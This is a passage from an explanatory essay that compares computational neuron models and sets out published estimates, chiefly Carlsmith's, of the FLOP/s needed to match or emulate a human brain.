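Once the voltage v passes a certain point, the squared term makes it accelerate upwards, so the equation itself generates the rise of the spike. When v reaches 30, the model resets v to c and adds d to u, which delays the next spike. With a = 0.02, b = 0.2, c = −65 and d = 8, the neuron's firing slows under a steady input. Changing c to −50 and d to 2 makes it fire in bursts, because the voltage restarts closer to the next spike and u takes several spikes to build up. By Izhikevich's count, simulating one millisecond takes 13 FLOP. But u doesn't stand for any particular ion channel, so the model can't predict what a drug that blocks sodium channels would do.

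The Hodgkin–Huxley model does include the channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived it in 1952 from measurements on the giant axon of a squid:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

The capacitance C determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. In each term, g is the conductance with every channel open, and E is the voltage at which the current changes direction.

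The gating variables m, h and n are numbers between 0 and 1. A potassium channel behaves as if it had four gates that must all be open for ions to pass. If each gate is open with probability n, the fraction of open channels is n⁴. A sodium channel behaves as if it had three fast gates, each open with probability m, and one slower gate, open with probability h. Each gating variable follows an equation of the same form:

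dm/dt = α_m(V)(1 − m) − β_m(V) m

Here α_m is the rate at which closed gates open, and β_m is the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage, and this dependence produces the spike. At rest, m is about 0.05 and h about 0.6, so fewer than one sodium channel in 10,000 is open. A small rise in voltage opens some of the fast gates. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more gates. If m reached 0.9 before h changed, 44 percent of the channels would be open, nearly 6,000 times as many as at rest. The slow gates then close, the potassium gates open, and the voltage falls again. The model therefore needs no separate rule for the threshold or the reset.

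Izhikevich found that the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs time steps of 0.1 milliseconds and that each step takes 120 FLOP, which comes to 1,200 FLOP per millisecond. Each of the six α and β functions contains an exponential, which he counts as ten operations, so exponentials account for half of the 120 FLOP. *Mechanistic bridges* still counts an exponential as ten operations.

All three models treat the cell as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides it into short segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbours in proportion to the difference in their voltages. This allows a dendrite to produce a local spike that never reaches the cell body. Such models can have thousands of compartments, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may often be enough. Simulating a thousand compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley channels takes about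 1.2 million FLOP per millisecond. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) allows only 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for a multi-compartment neuron, citing Izhikevich. His figure is for a single compartment, so the paper's estimate is too low by a factor of roughly the number of compartments.

Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms in steps of about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second). An ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open, and simulating a single millisecond takes around 500 billion steps. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, typical runs cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and even powerful hardware extends this to only a few microseconds. They expect molecular dynamics to contribute indirectly, by supplying values such as channel properties for coarser models.

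| Model | What it adds | What it still omits | FLOP per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | A decaying voltage and a rule for spikes | Bursts, adaptation, ion channels, the cell's shape | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich | A recovery variable and many firing patterns | Ion channels, the cell's shape | 13 with long steps, hundreds or thousands with short ones |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Ion channels that generate the spike | The cell's shape | A few hundred to well over 1,000 |
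| Multi-compartment | Dendrites and local spikes | Most of the cell's chemistry | About 1,200 per compartment |
| Molecular dynamics | Individual atoms | Everything outside a tiny patch of the cell | Impractical beyond microseconds |

### Why the cost estimates disagree

The Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 90 times as much computation as Izhikevich's model, by his count. But Skocik and Long (2014) conclude in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* that the two take about the same amount, and that only the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron takes clearly less.

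Much of the disagreement is about the time step. Izhikevich used Euler's method for every model, with one-millisecond steps for his own. Skocik and Long worked out how short the steps had to be to solve each model's equations accurately. If the Izhikevich model needed steps of 0.01 milliseconds, it would require about 1,300 FLOP per millisecond instead of 13, slightly more than Izhikevich's figure for Hodgkin–Huxley.

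Skocik and Long also tried better numerical methods. One, exponential Euler, holds the other variables constant during a step and uses the exact exponential solution. The earlier LIF calculation used the same correction. Storing the α and β functions in tables avoids calculating exponentials at every step.

The two comparisons use different standards of accuracy. Skocik and Long ask whether the computer has solved the equations correctly. Izhikevich wants realistic firing patterns, and a modeller can tune his four parameters to produce them with one-millisecond steps, even if the result is a poor solution of the equations. But the neuron's behaviour may change when somebody else runs it with a different step size.

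*On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2020) went further than Skocik and Long. In its tests of regular firing, the Hodgkin–Huxley model without lookup tables was the most accurate and took little computing time, while the Izhikevich model took the most. The tables made Hodgkin–Huxley slower and less accurate. The paper also concludes that FLOP counts are a poor guide to how long a model takes to run. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to leave out ion channels in a single-compartment model. A better reason is that the Hodgkin–Huxley model has tens of parameters, which researchers must measure or guess for every type of cell.

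### What a model synapse includes

The simplest model of a synapse is a fixed weight, and adding it to the receiving cell's voltage takes one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith uses this as his low estimate and 100 FLOP per spike as his high one.

In a real synapse, the current rises and decays over several milliseconds. Modellers usually describe this with one or two exponentials, which Carlsmith, citing an estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar, says takes at least 40 FLOP per spike. The exponentials can describe either the current itself or the synapse's conductance. Modelling the conductance is more realistic, because the current then also depends on the receiving cell's voltage, but it takes more computation.

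A synapse's strength also changes from one spike to the next. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, each spike uses up a fraction of a limited store of neurotransmitter, which then recovers. If a spike uses half the store and recovery has a time constant of 800 milliseconds, a second spike has half the effect of the first if it comes immediately, and 82 percent if it comes 800 milliseconds later.

In *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020) counted the operations in three published simulations, including synapses and assuming that each synapse receives one spike a second. A simple point neuron needed 230 FLOP per millisecond, a point neuron with conductance-based synapses and short-term synaptic changes needed 17,000, and a neuron with detailed dendrites needed 8.5 million. The two point neurons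 differ in other ways too, but the 74-fold gap between them suggests that synapses can account for most of the computation even when the cell model is simple.

None of these figures includes long-term plasticity. A common model of it is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell and weakens if the order is reversed. The effect fades as the interval between the two spikes grows. If the maximum change is 1 percent and the time constant is 20 milliseconds, a 5-millisecond interval strengthens the synapse by 0.78 percent and a 40-millisecond interval by 0.14 percent. Basic STDP doesn't capture some effects of bursts and firing frequency, so more elaborate versions account for several spikes at once or simulate the calcium that triggers the change.

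A model without long-term plasticity can't form lasting new memories. An experience can alter its voltages, synaptic currents and stores of neurotransmitter, but these return to normal within seconds, after which the experience can't affect what the network does. Activity circulating through the network could preserve some information for longer. Izhikevich points out that a neuron able to switch between resting and steady firing could serve as a short-term memory. But interrupting that activity would erase the memory, whereas people keep their memories through deep anaesthesia. Old memories could survive if the model copied the weights that store them, so an emulated person might resemble a patient with severe amnesia who remembers childhood but not this morning's conversation.

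### Replacing one neuron with a deep network

Another way to measure a neuron's complexity is to ask how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, describes early work by Poirazi and Mel (2003), who found that an artificial network needs at least two layers to predict the output of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. One layer corresponds to the dendrites and the other to the threshold at the cell body. The early studies predicted average firing rates, which is easier than predicting individual spikes.

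Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed multi-compartment model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex. They fed random patterns of spikes into the model's synapses and recorded the voltage at the cell body and the output spikes. The networks were trained to predict both from the input, millisecond by millisecond. They were temporally convolutional, meaning they applied the same learned filters to successive stretches of recent input.

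Their preprint reports that an accurate match required seven layers. The network explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. For spikes, its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.9911. This is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without. Chance would be 0.5. Because spikes are rare, a high AUC can coexist with many false alarms. For a neuron that fires once a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of the silent milliseconds adds about ten false spikes a second.

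*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, the version published in *Neuron* in 2021, gives a range of five to eight layers. It also reports that the network predicted well on inputs very different from its training data. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

NMDA receptors respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, but at rest magnesium ions block their channels. The block lifts only when the surrounding membrane is already partly excited. Several active synapses close together on a dendrite can therefore produce a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron adds its inputs wherever they arrive, so it misses this interaction. Beniaguev and colleagues needed only one hidden unit to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron.

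Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reported the result as showing that five to eight layers are needed to represent one biological neuron. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the network imitated another model, and an accurate imitation would repeat any errors that model makes about real dendrites. *Is realistic neuronal modeling realistic?* (2016) tested three published models of layer 5 pyramidal neurons on simple challenges and concluded that such models work poorly outside the problems they were designed for.

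The number of layers needed also depends on the accuracy required and the type of network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that Beniaguev's network performed close to its maximum with four layers, and that the seven-layer version has 9.2 million trainable parameters. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, imitating the neuron takes about 18 million FLOP per millisecond. That is roughly twice what Cremonesi and Schürmann counted for a detailed neuron, though their cell model was different. A later design, the ELM neuron, uses slowly decaying memory variables and matches the same input-output relationship with fewer than ten thousand parameters. At the same two operations per parameter, it would need less than 20,000 FLOP per millisecond, so the large network is a poor guide to the minimum computation needed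 to imitate a neuron.

The result also doesn't imply that a neuron can do whatever a seven-layer network can. Predicting the path of a falling leaf might also take a deep network, but the leaf doesn't have that network's abilities. There is some direct evidence about what a neuron can compute. In *Dendritic Action Potentials and Computation in Human Layer 2/3 Cortical Neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded spikes in human dendrites that were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and became smaller as the input grew stronger. This would let one dendrite compute the exclusive OR (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. A unit that compares a weighted sum with a positive threshold can't do this, because each weight would have to exceed the threshold on its own, and then their sum would exceed it too.

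Human neurons may also be harder to imitate than rat neurons. In *What Makes Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons Functionally Complex*, Aizenbud and colleagues (2024) measured a neuron's complexity by how hard it was to fit a deep network to it. Models of human cells scored higher than models of rat cells, mainly because of the human cells' larger dendritic surface, their branching and their NMDA receptors. A modeller who tests simplifications only on rodent cells may therefore remove too much detail for human ones.

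Trained networks can also replace detailed neuron models in simulations. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (2022) describes a network that reproduced the effect of NMDA receptors, including the extra response to two inputs in quick succession. If such replacements are reliable, a large simulation could keep the effects of dendrites without calculating the current in every compartment.

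### Glia, neuromodulators and gap junctions

Every model so far describes a neuron that receives spikes and sends spikes. Animal experiments show that other kinds of signal also affect behaviour.

Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, placed zebrafish larvae in a virtual environment where swimming no longer moved them forward. The fish struggled for a while and then gave up. During the failed attempts, neurons that release noradrenaline raised the calcium level in glial cells, which then suppressed swimming. Stimulating the glia made the fish stop, and disabling them made the fish less likely to give up. Glia were part of the mechanism that made the fish give up, so a model with only the fish's neurons would need something else to fill that role.

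Zhou and Palmiter (1995) bred mice that could not make dopamine, a neuromodulator. The mice barely moved, stopped eating and drinking enough, and died within weeks of birth. Injections of L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, restored feeding and movement. This suggests that the lack of dopamine, rather than miswiring, caused the problem, because an injection could hardly have rewired the brain so quickly. A map of the mouse's synapses alone would not show how much dopamine was present.

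*Role of Olivary Electrical Coupling in Cerebellar Motor Learning* (Van Der Giessen et al., 2008) reports that mice without connexin 36, a protein that forms most gap junctions between neurons, were worse at learning precisely timed movements. The evidence for gap junctions is somewhat weaker because the mice lacked the protein throughout development, and their brains may have compensated in other ways.

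Simulating these mechanisms need not take much computation. A gap junction passes a current proportional to the difference between two voltages, and calculating it takes about three FLOP per step. Neuromodulators usually change slowly and affect many cells at once, so a few variables might describe their level in a whole region. Carlsmith considers it plausible that such processes matter for what a brain can do but add little to the total computation. Measuring them is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings of neuromodulators and neuropeptides are still sparse, and that most connectomes contain little information about which receptors a synapse has.

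### Simple or detailed by default

When researchers can't yet tell which details matter, some begin with a simple model and add a detail only when the model fails without it. Others assume that a detail matters until somebody shows that it can be left out.

Carlsmith gives a good argument for starting with a simple model. A process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore summarise or omit everything else in the cell. Simple models have had some success at this. Carlsmith cites results from Gerstner and Naud (2009) in which an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6 percent of a pyramidal cell's spikes and 81.6 percent of an interneuron's. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted the voltage of a detailed pyramidal neuron model with more than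 90 percent accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying a single nonlinear function. Because the inputs resembled those in a living brain, this result suggests that a neuron may not use its full complexity most of the time.

Simple models also make failures easier to interpret. If a network of LIF neurons fails to produce a rhythm and adding adaptation fixes this, the modeller has learned something about adaptation. When a model with thousands of uncertain parameters fails, there are too many possible explanations. Such a model can also succeed for the wrong reasons, because quite different combinations of channels can produce nearly the same spikes.

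Those who prefer to start with detail reply that the tests are too easy. Gerstner and Naud's figures come from cells that received current directly at the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. Carlsmith acknowledges that nobody can reliably measure the pattern of inputs a dendrite receives in a living animal, and that some dendritic effects appear only with particular patterns. A simple model could pass every available test because none of them triggers the mechanism it lacks. He compares this with predicting a conversation's volume and turn-taking without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. *The case for emulating insect brains* therefore treats integrate-and-fire neurons as almost certainly too simple, even for an insect.

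How much detail to include depends partly on the purpose. A LIF network may be a sensible start for building a machine that performs a task, since success at the task is the test. A model meant to predict how a drug will affect a particular brain needs to include the channels on which the drug acts. The argument for detail seems stronger for a faithful emulation, but only for details that somebody can measure, because a guessed ion channel adds computation and another way for the model to be wrong.

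The most informative experiments compare models with and without a particular detail, as Beniaguev and colleagues did with NMDA receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues propose doing this for entire nervous systems, by collecting as much data as possible from worms, larval zebrafish and flies and then testing which details can be left out of the models. Small animals make such tests practical, but the results may not apply to people. Most neurons in the worm *C. elegans* don't fire the sodium spikes that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is based on, and they have nothing like the large branching dendrites of a human pyramidal cell.

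## How many operations per second a human brain would take

Simulating 86 billion LIF neurons in real time, at 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond each, would take between 3.4 × 10^14 and 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This estimate leaves out the synapses and assumes that the simplest spiking model is good enough. Published estimates for a whole human brain range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, mostly because researchers disagree about what the computer has to reproduce.

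Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells and their signals. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up the computation they need for it to the whole brain. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply and the laws of thermodynamics, and the communication method starts from the rate at which information moves around the brain.

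### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method carries the most weight in Carlsmith's conclusions. He multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate, which gives the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second, and then by the FLOP needed to model each arrival:

Low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

High: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

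The firing rate is much lower than in many older estimates. Nick Bostrom used about 100 spikes per second in 1998, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used 200 in 1999. Some neurons do fire that fast for short periods, but the brain does not have enough energy to sustain that rate on average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At 13 spikes per second, they would use more than the whole body does. He estimated that the cortex averages 0.16 spikes per second. Recordings from living animals often show higher rates, but they may be biased because active cells are easier to find with an electrode than silent ones. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the high estimate would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s.

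Of the three factors, the FLOP per spike affects the result most, since it varies by a factor of 100, while the number of synapses and the firing rate each vary by a factor of 10. But the choice to count operations only when a synapse receives a spike, as Carlsmith's method does, matters more than any of them. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each synapse is updated 1,000 times per second instead of 0.1 to 1. Even at one FLOP per update, the total is between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, so the lowest figure from this method equals the highest from Carlsmith's.

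The right method depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. If a current only decays exponentially, a program can wait for the next spike and calculate the whole decay in one operation, so counting spikes is reasonable. But if learning depends on chemical reactions that respond continuously to the surrounding voltage, the program may have to simulate them step by step.

### Adding the neurons and learning

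A program usually has to update a neuron at every time step to find out whether it fires. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but at these firing rates there are also 1,000 to 10,000 one-millisecond steps for every spike. The neurons can therefore take about as much computation as the synapses. Carlsmith scales several models up to a round 10^11 neurons:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
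|---|---|---|
| Artificial network unit, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, 1 ms steps | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment, 0.1 ms steps | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 2 × 10^10 | about 2 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith takes the first three rows as his range and considers even the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than task performance requires. He gives the last row little weight because a smaller network might do the same job. The ELM neuron later did, and using it for all 86 billion neurons would bring the total below 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about a thousand times less than the last row.

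Dendrites are the main uncertainty in this part of the estimate. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that their branching shape limits the computation they can add. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs first go to 10 dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear function, the total rises only to 1,120. Since a tree can't have more branching points than inputs, dendrites can multiply the computation by at most about 11.

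This argument assumes that the program processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts only the inputs that receive a spike, and on that count dendrites can make a much larger difference. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, receives on average one spike per millisecond. Processing that spike takes 1 FLOP, and the cell body takes another 10. If the program also had to update 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, the total would rise from 11 FLOP per millisecond to more than 1,000.

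Learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it. A simple rule that adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the cells on either side takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The gradient methods that train artificial networks roughly double the computation of a network that doesn't learn. A model by Benna and Fusi (2016), in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds to protect old memories, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which leaves his range unchanged. Some changes are also slow enough that a model could use a lot of computation for each one without adding much to the total. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the small spines that carry synapses on dendrites appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

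He argues that glia, neuromodulators and other signals leave the range unchanged because they are generally slower, less precise or less common than spikes. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each glial cell took as much computation as a neuron, the total would only double. Gap junctions are a possible exception because they pass current continuously, so a program might have to update them at every step. They would add little computation only if they were at least 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses.

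Cremonesi and Schürmann's operation counts provide a check on these figures. For 86 billion neurons, their simplest point-neuron model would need 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. Their point neuron with conductance-based synapses would need about 1.5 × 10^18, and their neuron with detailed dendrites about 7 × 10^20. Existing simulation methods tend to give results near or above the top of his range. But programmers designed these methods to study tissue, and may have kept details that aren't needed to perform a task.

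### What the same method says about a computer chip

Carlsmith also tries the mechanistic method on a machine whose speed he knows. The V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. An investigator who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching the chip takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

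Something similar could be true of neurons. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways, according to a 2017 analysis by Wärnberg and Kumar. If many neurons carry the same signal because each is unreliable, a noise-free computer could represent the signal once. Carlsmith finds such reasons for a lower figure more persuasive than the reasons for a higher one. But the comparison with the chip can also make the figure too low, by leading an investigator to leave out processes that the brain relies on. Engineers designed transistors so that their internal physics wouldn't matter, whereas evolution could use any process in a cell that helped.

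### Scaling up from the eye

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, suits the functional method well. Researchers can control the light that enters it, record the spikes that leave it, and say roughly what it does. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated it as a detector of edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting on one patch of the scene, and people can't tell separate images apart if they arrive faster than about ten per second. This gives:

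10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

By Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this ratio to 100,000 and used it to estimate 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina estimate can also be scaled by the number of neurons or synapses instead of by mass. The brain has perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec preferred mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues have different structures and constraints, and preferred to count neurons. Across the measures Carlsmith considers, Moravec's figure for the retina gives between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

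Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to a very wide range of light levels. More recent models predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons whose axons form the optic nerve. Carlsmith gets 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina from a model by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), and 10^14 from one by Batty and colleagues (2017). These figures are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's estimate, and imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

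These higher figures are uncertain. Most of the computation in the Maheswaranathan model takes place in a first layer that all the simulated cells share, so the figure per cell depends on how many cells the model predicts. For ten cells, it uses about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, but for 2,500 it would use only about 10^7. Carlsmith uses the smaller figure but says he has no clear way to choose. Neither model learns, and the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does, so even an accurate figure for the retina might not apply elsewhere.

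### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Image classifiers allow the same method to be tried on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), uses the network EfficientNet-B2, which takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify one picture. The right label is among its top five guesses about 95 percent of the time, close to human accuracy on the same test. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

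The primary visual cortex, or V1, contains between 0.3 and 3 percent of the brain's neurons. Scaling up the network's computation by neuron count gives only 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This estimate assumes that V1 only classifies images and that the network does so as well as a person, and both assumptions are false. In nearly half of the 307 neurons that Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded in monkey V1, the picture accounted for less than 15 percent of the variation in firing. In mice, the animal's movements also predict V1 activity. Classifiers also fail on altered or unusual images that people recognise easily.

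Nobody knows how large a correction these differences require. If classification used 1 percent of V1's capacity, and matching human performance took ten times the network's computation, the estimate would rise a thousandfold, to between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 operations per second. Both values are illustrative, and changing them can produce almost any answer. Carlsmith treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low, and it can't support a much stronger conclusion.

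### The thermodynamic limit

Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules.

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. It can therefore erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second. A 2016 calculation by Sandberg, which Carlsmith cites, gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^22. Sandberg's limit is higher because he uses a minimum energy of 1.3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, which would be correct at about −137 °C but not at body temperature.

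This limit applies to bit erasures, not FLOPs. Converting it to FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. That assumption fails for some physical processes. A planet orbiting a star loses almost no energy and erases practically no bits, yet a computer has to keep doing arithmetic to follow its path. If neurons made use of processes like that, the brain could stay within Landauer's limit while a simulation of it needed far more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

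There is little evidence that neurons are so efficient. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy to handle information. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support only about 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits per second. This is close to Carlsmith's mechanistic range, although the comparison depends on treating a bit as comparable to a FLOP. Carlsmith thinks the brain is unlikely to require more FLOP/s than the thermodynamic limit allows, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

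The communication method has had less scrutiny. The research group AI Impacts estimated how often signals cross connections in the brain, then used the ratio of communication to arithmetic in a few existing computers to convert this into about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The method assumes that this ratio is similar in brains and computers. Carlsmith did not check the estimate and relies on it very little.

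### The cost at each level of detail

Carlsmith asks what is enough to perform tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report asks what it would take to emulate the brain, and gives a separate answer for each level of detail:

| Level of emulation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons, with continuous activity levels | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology (compartments and ion channels) | 10^22 |
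| Metabolome (concentrations of small molecules) | 10^25 |
| Proteome (concentrations of proteins) | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which matches this table without its last row. That row, which includes single molecules, raises the top of the range by 13 orders of magnitude.

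Each row of the table estimates roughly how many FLOP/s an emulation would need if it had to include the level of detail in that row. Better measurements of synapse numbers or firing rates might move a row by a factor of about ten, but they would barely narrow the range between the lowest and highest rows. Narrowing that range would take experiments showing which details a model can leave out. Most participants in a 2007 workshop on brain emulation expected the necessary level to lie between a spiking network and the metabolome. The estimates for those two levels still differ by a factor of ten million, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

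The individual rows are rough too. Carlsmith notes that the figure for a spiking network doesn't fit the method used elsewhere in the table, which would give 10^19 FLOP per second (10^15 synapses at 10 FLOP each, with 1,000 steps per second). Both figures are well above his own range for simple spiking models, largely because they include operations for every synapse at every step.

### Enough, the minimum and the "equivalent"

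Popular comparisons often state how many FLOP/s the brain "is equivalent to". Carlsmith avoids this phrase and explains why with an analogy. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one other bridge across the river. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, the number of bricks "equivalent" to it has no clear meaning until somebody explains what the number is for.

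The number of operations per second a brain would take could mean the fewest FLOP/s with which some program could do everything a person can do. That number may well exist, but studying one brain can't reveal it, just as studying one bridge can't reveal the most economical design. It could also mean the FLOP/s needed by a program that works the way a brain does, and the answer then depends on how close the resemblance has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom's table lists such answers. Or it could mean the FLOP/s needed by a system that engineers could discover with realistic training methods. This is more useful for predicting AI, but it depends on the methods as much as on the brain. Some writers seem to want something like the rated speed of a computer chip, but a brain has no instruction set that would define such a speed.

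If detailed models of every neuron take 10^21 FLOP/s, that shows that 10^21 is enough, provided the models are right, but not that a machine with 10^15 would fail. To establish that, somebody would have to show that no sufficiently more efficient method exists, which is generally much harder. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, suspected that for at least some tasks the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible. For those tasks, the minimum would be close to the amount needed to copy the brain's method, but Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

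### Carlsmith's conclusions and the higher estimates

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and he sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is required. These probabilities are his own judgments rather than results of a statistical analysis. His median estimate for the kind of brain model that best fits his mechanistic evidence is also about 10^15. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

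His central figure depends mainly on the judgements that a program can ignore synapses between spikes and that dendrites add little computation. Both are reasonable but have little direct evidence, and reversing either could raise the estimate a hundredfold or more. His upper figure of 10^21 is safer because it allows for both being wrong.

Several people have nevertheless argued for about 10^21 operations per second. One of them, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, criticised Kurzweil in a 2015 blog post for reducing the brain to synapses and firing rates. Dettmers argued that spikes in the dendrites make a single neuron similar to a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network common in image recognition. He called his result a lower bound because it mostly leaves out the proteins and genes that also process information inside the cell.

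The point about dendrites is good, and later experiments have strengthened it, but the arithmetic is less convincing. Dettmers gives the brain about 10 trillion synapses, a tenth of the usual low estimate, but also gives the average neuron in the cerebellum 25,000 synapses. The cerebellum holds about three quarters of the brain's neurons, so it alone would have 1,600 trillion synapses. In fact, most of its neurons are tiny granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses each.

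Two other estimates give the same number. Paul Thagard reached 10^21 calculations per second in 2002 by counting proteins as processors, and Jack Tuszynski reached 10^21 FLOP/s in 2006 by counting possible computations in microtubules. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because each estimate attributes the computation to a different part of the cell. Evidence for one therefore doesn't support the others, and if all three were right, the total would be higher than any of them.

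### Comparison with current hardware

When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17. Nvidia rates its newer B200 accelerator at about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so a single chip exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate, and about 45 of them reach the top of his mechanistic range. Sixteen bits should be precise enough, since he guesses that eight would be enough for a synapse.

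El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers in a standard benchmark in 2024. That is 17 times the top of Carlsmith's range and slightly more than Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a spiking network. El Capitan would have to be nearly 600 times faster to reach 10^21 FLOP/s, and almost 6,000 times faster to run an emulation at the level of ion channels.

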